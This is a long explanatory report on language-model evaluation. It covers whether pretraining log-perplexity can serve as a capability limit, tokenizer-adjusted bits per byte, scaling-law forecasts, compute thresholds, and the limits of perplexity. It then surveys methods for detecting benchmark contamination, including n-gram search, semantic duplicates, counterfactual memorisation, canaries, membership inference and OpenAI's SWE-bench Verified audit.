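Two days later, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in roughly five to six months. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, though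 he says AI also contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

The ratio of seven depends heavily on where the earlier trend line starts. A fall of 0.022 a year comes to about 0.07 over the whole earlier period, but the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, so almost all the early progress came at the start. A line that began at GPT-4 would be nearly level, and the ratio would be much larger. It is safer to say that the number hardly moved for about three years after GPT-4 and then began to fall quickly.

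Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexities despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, helps explain why. It reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

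Pachocki could reply that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training only brings them out. If so, GPT-4's base model already contained much of what GPT-5.2 could do. This is possible, but it weakens the case for using log-perplexity as a limit. If GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 can have the same log-perplexity, a developer that stopped at a limit could still make its products far more capable.

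The mathematics results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts the account but asks how much of the relationship is causal, since nearly everything about these models improves with time. Newer models usually have better post-training as well as a better base, and the post does not separate the two effects. Pachocki concedes that no one could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

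The test text is also open to doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample does only limited harm to comparisons between models, because every model predicts the same text and a few unusually hard files raise all their scores. The narrowness of the sample is a bigger worry, since OpenAI's figure covers one company's code. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures how well models predict text from 546 domains, because a single figure for a mixed collection hides the differences between domains.

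A model can also improve at predicting code because its developer trained it on more code. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Ordinary test scores have a similar weakness. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that, for many standard tests, one can predict how training datasets will rank just by comparing their word frequencies with the test's. If a developer adds more programming text, its model may get better both at predicting code and at coding tests. The two measures would then be correlated without either showing a gain in general ability.

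### Comparing models that divide text differently

Soon after OpenAI, and with its permission, Microsoft tested its own base model on the same code and got 0.819, according to a statement by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that Mowshowitz reproduces. Suleyman described this as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than the one he had made privately to employees a month earlier, which included no such figure. He had told them that Microsoft's new base model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the compute, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026) reported, citing Business Insider.

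Suleyman considers the figures directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It is unusual for two companies to share one. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, which raises the log-perplexity, but the model makes fewer predictions.

Suppose two models each process a text of one million bytes. (A byte is the storage an English letter normally takes.) Model A's tokenizer divides the text into 250,000 tokens, and the model averages 0.80 nats on each. Model B's tokenizer makes 200,000 tokens, with an average of 0.95 nats. Model A seems clearly better. To compare the models fairly, one multiplies each average by the number of tokens, converts nats to bits by dividing by ln 2, and divides by the number of bytes:

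bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Model A: (0.80 × 250,000) / (0.693 × 1,000,000) = 0.289

Model B: (0.95 × 200,000) / (0.693 × 1,000,000) = 0.274

Model B predicts the text better, despite its worse log-perplexity. As compressors, they would reduce the million bytes to about 36,000 and 34,000 bytes.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz is concerned that the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, instead of 0.91. The new tokenizer could then have hidden real progress in part of the flat stretch. This change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

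Suleyman expects companies will need bits per byte and evaluation text they can share to compare their models. Some already report bits per byte. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* gives it for base models on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics, so the results don't rely on one kind of text. Taylor and McCoy propose another way to adjust for tokenizers in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Neither adjustment helps if the evaluation text resembles one developer's training data more than another's.

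### Forecasting large runs from small ones

Developers have a practical reason to trust log-perplexity, which is that they can predict it before paying for a large run. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. A common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of weights in the model (also called parameters) and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. The developer estimates E, A, B, a and b from the small runs.

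For illustration, let E = 1.7, A = B = 400, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have a loss of 1.7 + 0.082 + 0.082, or about 1.864. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes about four times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.832. The total loss falls by less than 2%, but the part above the floor of 1.7 falls by 19%.

OpenAI used this approach for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, including on internal code. This was a strong result for predicting loss, but predicting the model's capabilities from that loss was a separate problem.

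OpenAI also had some success with the second problem. It forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, though performance on some individual problems did not improve steadily with scale. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and then tests two ways of forecasting task scores.

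The usual way has two stages. The researcher predicts a loss from the planned compute, then predicts a task score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues, who did the work at Apple, predict the score directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each task. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 50% and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, and brings the score to about 65%. Another factor of ten brings it to 76%.

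In 130 experiments, Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each method to the smaller runs and used it to forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. Direct forecasts missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. They attributed the two-stage method's larger errors to first-stage errors carrying over into the second stage. In a breakdown by task, direct forecasts missed by 0.5 points on a set of science questions and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

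These results support OpenAI's case in one respect, because lower loss went with better performance within one family of models. Several measures of prediction error, including loss on evaluation text, tracked task accuracy closely, with an R² above 0.95, meaning the fitted curves accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores.

But the models in a family share their training data and differ mainly in scale. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second family on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, its scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, while its scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Those models were presumably still getting better at predicting web text, so their loss on web text alone would not have revealed that they could not program. The experiments also left out post-training and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of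 their weights for each token. Microsoft's new base model is a mixture-of-experts model, so the results may not apply to it.

Researchers also disagree about sudden jumps in ability, which matter a great deal if a limit is meant to stop development before a jump occurs. Krajewski and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who found that a jump can be an artefact of scoring. If a test gives credit only for a complete answer, steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues (2024) instead connect jumps to particular levels of loss, which is closer to Pachocki's view. Even if Du and colleagues are right, someone has to find the level for each ability, and so far developers have mostly done that by training the model and testing it.

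### Compute as a simpler measurement

Regulators already use another number from pretraining, the total amount of arithmetic. For each token, a model does roughly two operations per parameter when making its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore about

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to

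6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model in the example falls below that threshold, but would exceed it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Outsiders often lack the details needed for this calculation, since many companies publish neither the number of parameters nor the number of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Microsoft's model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 80 billion at a time, so using the larger figure would overestimate its compute by a factor of 35. The formula also covers only pretraining, while the Act counts cumulative training compute, so a developer has to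 add the later stages. The developer can check its total against the training records by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieved.

Compute is easier to compare than log-perplexity because it does not depend on a tokenizer or a choice of text. But it measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a post by the AI company Magic about its own training methods, suggests how much efficiency could differ between developers. Magic measured several open-weight base models on held-out text and got 0.678 bits per byte for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.695 for Kimi K2 and 0.619 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It then fitted a curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each score. By this estimate, its recipe is 127 times as efficient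 as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, 58 times as efficient as Kimi K2's and 15 times as efficient as Nemotron 3 Ultra's.

Magic reported these results about its own models and chose the test text, which would make the models look better if it resembled their training data. Still, Magic reports 0.647 bits per byte for a run of about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold. If that is even roughly right, a limit on compute gets looser as training recipes improve, unlike a limit on prediction error. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made the same point in a personal capacity. He wasn't sure log-perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development, but he thought it was much better than compute because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from efficiency.

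### Low prediction error with a wrong answer

Five researchers at Google DeepMind examined a more basic weakness, which is that log-perplexity averages over tokens. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, gave models a string of zeros and ones and asked them to copy it. Suppose a model can copy 1,000 zeros, giving each one a probability of 0.999. Now change the last digit to a one. The model keeps expecting a zero and gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.001. Its copy is wrong, but its log-perplexity is

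(999 × 0.001 + 6.91) / 1,000 ≈ 0.008.

The average loss is nearly perfect because the single mistake adds only 6.91 nats to a total that is divided by 1,000 tokens. In a longer string, the same mistake would barely change the average.

Veličković and colleagues proved that the example generalizes to a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. If such a model can confidently copy every opening stretch of some endless string, then for every sufficiently long stretch there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. This happens because changing one digit in a very long input barely changes the model's output. The proof assumes that the model always picks its most likely token, and the result is less clear when the model chooses tokens at random. Experiments with a small transformer and with Google's Gemma 3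 4B agreed with the theory, though Gemma's results were noisy.

Their second argument does not depend on long strings. Log-perplexity rewards a combination of being right and being suitably confident. Imagine a series of yes-or-no questions on which a model always has the same confidence. One model is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident. Another is right 85% of the time and always 80% confident. Their log-perplexities are

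−0.90 ln 0.99 − 0.10 ln 0.01 = 0.47

−0.85 ln 0.80 − 0.15 ln 0.20 = 0.43.

The second model has better log-perplexity but gives more wrong answers. Veličković and colleagues followed a small model through training and found that selecting by log-perplexity led to bad choices like this mostly because of shifts between the training and test data.

None of this refutes the broad relationship that OpenAI describes. The theorem proves that misleading strings exist, but not that they are common in real code or that they would reverse the order of two models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The theorem does matter for close comparisons, such as Microsoft's 0.819 against a similar figure from OpenAI, and for programs and proofs, where one wrong symbol among thousands can ruin the result. Fang and colleagues (2025) suggested calculating perplexity over a much smaller set of tokens, which would reduce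 the dilution, but Veličković and colleagues expect the problem with confidence to remain.

### Estimating quality from the weights alone

Judging a model from its weights would reduce the need for held-out text. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tried this with hundreds of published models, most of them for recognising images. A network stores its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. For each matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They fitted a curve in which the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off as λ^(−α). Their theory predicts that better-trained networks have smaller values of α.

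A measure that combined α with the size of the largest eigenvalue accounted for 89% of the variation in reported test error across a series of 19 related image models. Simpler measures based on the overall size of the weights also worked on good models, but often failed to tell well-trained models from badly trained ones.

The comparisons were mostly within series of models that share a design. Larger models in a series tend to be better, so almost anything that changes steadily with size would correlate with quality. Some series had only four or five models. The method could help someone with the weights notice that a network is poorly trained, but it gives a ranking or a warning and has no units in which developers could agree on a common limit. It is also no easier for outsiders to use on closed models, since they do not have the weights.

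### Evidence that would settle the matter

OpenAI could resolve some of the doubts with models it already has. It could republish its curve in bits per byte, which would remove the effect of any change in tokenizer. It could also add curves for other kinds of text, including text newer than all the models. If the flat stretch and the steep fall both appeared for news articles and scientific papers as well as for code, a change in the amount of programming text would be less likely to explain them.

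A stronger test would compare models that reached the same loss in different ways. A developer could train a large model on a little text and a smaller model on a lot, or use two different mixtures of data, and stop each run at the same loss in bits per byte. It would then post-train the models identically and compare their task scores, with enough repeated runs to allow for chance. If the scores agreed, loss would be measuring capability regardless of how the models were trained. The C4 experiment suggests that the scores would not always agree, and that developers would need separate loss figures for code, mathematics and other subjects. Universities could run this test on small models now.

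Testing Pachocki's claim about future abilities requires forecasts. Before testing a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70, OpenAI could publish the scores it expects on a list of difficult tasks, together with rival forecasts based only on the model's compute or its release date. The log-perplexity forecast would have to be more accurate than both rivals. Otherwise, log-perplexity might have tracked past breakthroughs only because it and models' abilities both improved over time.

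To set a limit on development, it is just as important to know how much a model can improve while its log-perplexity stays the same. OpenAI could apply its best current post-training to an old base model, such as GPT-4's, and compare the result with a modern system. If the result nearly matched the modern system, a cap on log-perplexity would need a second cap on what developers do after pretraining.

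## Whether a test score reflects ability or memory

Comparing log-perplexity with task scores is only useful if the task scores reflect ability. A model that works out its answers and one that has memorized them can get the same score. Developers look for contamination, meaning test material in the training data, mainly by searching that data. If they can also train the model again, they can measure how much the contamination raised the score. Outsiders have to infer what they can from the model's outputs.

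### Searching for shared word sequences

The usual search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For the question "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 5 of them. How many sheep does he have left?", a program removes the punctuation, converts capital letters to lowercase, and lists every run of 13 words. The question has 17 words, so it contains five such runs. The program processes every training document the same way and flags any that contains one of the five. The developer can remove the flagged documents before training, or report scores separately for questions with and without a match.

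To find overlap between test questions and training data, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and matches of 50 characters for GPT-4. The length is a compromise, since short runs produce more coincidental matches and long ones miss copies with small edits. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to coincidental matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) shows two different questions that match because their answer options are arranged the same way.

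Paraphrases are a more serious problem. The search misses "After selling 5 of his 17 sheep, how many does the farmer have?" because it shares no more than two consecutive words with the original. Yet *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* reports that models trained on rephrased test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three popular tests, covering general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

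Translations escape detection for the same reason. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of training text in 36 languages, therefore searched the English originals before translating them and flagged 34,969 documents. It also ran a training comparison to check that removing these documents had no measurable effect on later results. This is reassuring about the flagged documents, but any paraphrases the search missed would have been in the training data on both sides of the comparison.

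### Questions that teach the same solution

Deliberately rephrasing a test shows what could happen, but not how often it happens in real training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which they chose because that data is public. They looked for "semantic duplicates", items that would teach a model to solve a test question despite being worded differently. A program turned each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the training items closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether they were duplicates. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data.

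Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. They then tried developers' published search methods on these duplicates. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

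Some of these duplicates are arguably practice. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another program that does the same job. Programmers learn from such examples, and an employer would be happy for a model to learn from them too. Duplicates are a concern because they might improve a model's score on one test without improving the skill the test is supposed to measure.

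Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, but it did not rise on TrueDetective, a related test. They call this pattern "shallow generalization". The comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

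In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for real data. Scores on MuSR questions without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. But their search found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows the possible effect of contamination at that rate, not that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was too high.

They also found that at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, even though the Olmo team had a procedure for removing test questions. The team has since fixed the error.

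### Training with and without a text

A match shows that a text was in the training data, but not how much the model learned from it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a quantity that does. The counterfactual memorisation of a text x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), with x in S] − E[M(A(S), x), with x not in S].

Here S is a random part of the available training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's performance on x. E is the average over many choices of S and over the randomness of training. Zhang and colleagues define M as the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. For a test question, M could be the chance of a correct answer.

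Suppose a developer trains eight small models and includes a news report in the data for four of them. Those four predict 82%, 78%, 85% and 75% of its tokens correctly, an average of 80%. The other four predict 50%, 46%, 55% and 49%, an average of 50%. The report's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The standard error is about 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For a nursery rhyme that appears on thousands of websites, both groups might score 97%, so its counterfactual memorisation would be zero even though every model could recite it.

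Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the same 400 models provided an estimate for every document. Document rankings from separate groups of six models were inconsistent, while those from groups of 96 largely agreed. The models had only about 112 million parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

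Near-duplicates complicate contamination checks, as the nursery rhyme shows. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores, because the models trained without one copy had usually trained on another. If fifty websites reproduce a test question, removing one copy will change very little, so the developer has to find and remove all fifty, including paraphrases.

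In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) made controlled comparisons with far fewer training runs. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and planted test questions, book passages and invented biographies in the training data. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, comparing planted and unplanted questions in a single model gives a fair estimate of the average effect of planting a question, though not of the effect of planting any particular one.

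One copy in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three of the tests. The same number of copies had less effect in a run on 500 billion tokens than in one on 100 billion. In smaller models, texts that Wei and colleagues planted only in the last quarter of training left the strongest trace, while texts planted only in the first quarter had left no measurable trace by the end. The number of matches in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

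Planting some of a test's questions in Hubble's pretraining data mostly did not help the model answer the rest, and planting paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help it answer the originals. This seems to conflict with the results on Olmo 3, possibly because Wei and colleagues planted the questions among billions of other pretraining tokens, while Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model and included worked solutions. If that is the reason, developers should search their post-training data most carefully.

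### Planted strings and exposure

A developer can also test how readily training memorises rare text by planting a "canary", a random string that could not have come from anywhere else. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure for this called exposure. The tester chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills in random digits, and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester ranks every possible number by the probability the model gives it. Then

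exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string).

With 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million, a planted string at rank 1 has an exposure of 20 bits, and one at rank 1,024 has 20 − 10 = 10 bits. A string that the model never trained on is equally likely to have any rank, so chance alone would give it an exposure of 10 bits or more only 1 time in 1,024.

In one experiment with nine-digit numbers, the planted number ranked first among a billion candidates, an exposure of about 30 bits. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by a single digit. Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so testers usually compare the planted string with a random sample. If none of 1,000 sampled candidates ranks above it, its exposure is probably around 10 bits or more. To estimate a higher value, the tester has to fit a curve to the sample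 and extend it.

Exposure can detect memorisation that the model's answers do not reveal, because the probability of a planted code can rise slightly without the model ever producing it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore uses exposure alongside a test of whether the model writes out the code. Exposure values depend on the number of candidates, so 10 bits out of a possible 20 is not the same result as 10 out of 30. Canaries measure how a training process treats random strings, which may be quite different from how it treats a well-known exam question.

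### Guessing whether a text was in training

An outsider who cannot search the training data or plant text in it can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in that data. The simplest version measures a text's log-perplexity and classifies low values as a sign that the model trained on it. This requires token probabilities. It also produces false positives on easy text, since a model will predict a simple sentence well whether or not it has trained on it.

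The AUC, a common measure of a method's accuracy, is the chance that the method gives a random text from the training data a higher membership score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. Some early studies reported values around 0.8, but they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it, so a method could do well by telling old text from new.

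Hubble allows a fairer comparison because the inserted texts were chosen at random. For MMLU questions in the largest model, the best simple method had an AUC of 0.58 for one copy, 0.73 for four, 0.94 for sixteen and nearly 1 for 64. Outsiders can therefore detect heavy repetition quite well, but they can detect a single copy only slightly better than chance.

Those methods might have failed because they were crude. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a much stronger one. It trains comparison models with and without each text, as in the measurement of counterfactual memorisation, and checks which group the target model resembles more. They trained over 4,000 models and used 128 for each target. When the target went through its data once and had about 20 training tokens per parameter,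 a standard ratio, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The largest of these targets, with a billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.55. One smaller target with fewer tokens per parameter reached 0.75. Of the 1,000 texts that the method scored highest for one model, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. An outsider could rarely use this method on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models on similar data.

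The results may be poor because a model can store very little about the average text it trains on. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how much information the models could store. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, it can store an average of about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.2 bits for a question of 100 tokens. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for reliable membership inference on an average text.

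The capacity figure depends on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. A lower capacity would leave even less room for each text. But a model does not divide its capacity equally among texts, and a test question that appears on many websites can take up far more than the average share.

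### Prompting for the text and testing the order

Extraction requires only black-box access. The tester gives the model the opening of a test question and sees whether it continues word for word. A long and distinctive continuation is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, while a short or predictable one is weaker evidence. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can output a string without having memorized it, because it can calculate the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and because clever prompts can make models output almost any string.

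Failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of the 713 texts they had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. In Hubble, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's log-perplexity on it, but a test of word-for-word recall showed a difference only with sixteen copies.

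Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of a test's questions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the test should have no preference for the published order over a shuffled one. A model that trained on the published file may have memorised the sequence. The tester computes the probability of the whole test in its published order and in m shuffled orders. If k of the shuffled orders are more probable, the p-value is

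p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

If a model assigns none of 100 shuffles a higher probability than the original order, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test requires token probabilities but no knowledge of the training data. To validate a faster version, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on data that included ten known test sets. They reliably detected the sets that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared twice. They found little sign of contamination in four public models.

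*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to several 7-billion-parameter models on multilingual tests and found contamination in all but one. The models and tests were different, so both results may be right. But the method's guarantee against false alarms depends on the published order being arbitrary. If a reading test keeps all the questions about one passage together, even a model that has never trained on it may assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues avoided this in their validation by shuffling each test before adding it to the training data. No one can do this for a test that is already public. The method can also miss individual questions scattered across the web, because they don't preserve the published order.

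### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported bug, and hidden tests check the repair. Developers widely used the benchmark to show progress until 23 February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that they stop using it.

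The audit's best-known figure measures flawed tasks, not contamination. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the hidden tests or the problem description. Some tests rejected correct repairs because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned.

These flaws helped to reveal contamination. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, its score rose by about as much as the best score by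 any model had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the task and the correct repair, and tried different ways to get the model to recall them. A language model graded the answers, and a second check was used to find cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or repairs.

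The published examples vary in strength as evidence that a model trained on the repair. GPT-5.2 gave a condition from the repair that was not in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines exactly, but the repair deleted those lines. They had been in the project's public source code beforehand, so the model could have known them without training on the repair. Similarly, GPT-5.2 could have learned about "edit_only" from the software's release notes. Such knowledge still gives a model an unfair advantage on the test, but a well-informed programmer would have it too.

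The audit makes a convincing case that memory affected some results, but it does not estimate how many of the 500 tasks were contaminated or what the scores would have been otherwise. It reports no search of the training data, although OpenAI has that data for its own models. OpenAI could only question the other two models.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, after finding fewer and milder cases of recall in the newer test. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

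### How far outside tests can replace a search

The methods differ most in what one can conclude when they find nothing.

| Method | Access needed | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for shared word sequences | Training data | The text was probably there; a few matches are coincidences | Paraphrases and translations may remain |
| Training with and without the text | Ability to train again | The difference shows how much the text helped | The text had little effect, or other copies remained |
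| Membership inference | Token probabilities; the strong version also needs comparison models | Good evidence only for text with many copies | A single copy remains quite possible |
| Extraction by prompting | Black-box | Strong evidence if the passage is long and distinctive | Almost nothing |
| Question-order test | Token probabilities | The test file was in the data, if its order was arbitrary | Scattered questions may remain |

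Tests run without access to the training data can show that a model trained on a benchmark, particularly one that appeared many times in the data. They cannot rule it out, so someone still has to search the data to verify a developer's claim that a score is free of contamination. They also cannot give a corrected score, because a model that recognises a question might have answered it correctly without having trained on it.

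Developers cannot prove that a score reflects ability rather than memory by searching the training data for test questions. A search for matching word sequences will miss most training questions that teach the same solution in other words. A search by meaning finds many more, but someone then has to decide which ones invalidate the score and which are legitimate training material. Training a model without the suspect documents would measure their effect, although for a large model the developer would have to rely on smaller training runs.

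The tester can avoid much of this problem for both sides by writing new questions after training has finished, as in dynamic tests. If the new questions and the published ones are equally hard, a lower score on the new ones suggests that memory helped. The tester can compare their difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training data contains neither.

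## What in training caused a measured property

Testing a model on new questions can show that it has a skill, but not which part of its training produced that skill. An explanation of the skill's origin has to hold for the training recipe (the data, settings and procedure used in a run), not just for one of the models the recipe can produce.

Suppose a model made with recipe A scores 1.5 points higher than one made with recipe B on the same test. A customer choosing between these two models can use that result directly, but a developer choosing a recipe also has to allow for variation between seeds. If its standard deviation is σ and the developer trains n models with each recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

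σ × √(2/n).

If the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe (σ) is 1 point and each recipe is trained once, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 1.4 points. A gap of 1.5 points then doesn't show that one recipe is better, since two equally good recipes would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time. With eight runs per recipe, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the same gap would be three standard errors. That takes sixteen training runs instead of two, which is expensive for large models, so most of what researchers know about σ comes from small ones.

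### How much repeated runs differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied this variation by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia suite. With the originals, this made ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text and settings and differed only in their seeds, which changed the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents into batches.

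Total scores on multiple-choice tests were mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were much less so. The paper compares answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as for random guesses among four options, two runs chose the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions. Two models with equal scores can therefore fail on quite different questions, and an explanation of why a model got one question right may not hold for the next run. Disagreement should be smaller for strong models, since two models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly must agree on at least 80% of them.

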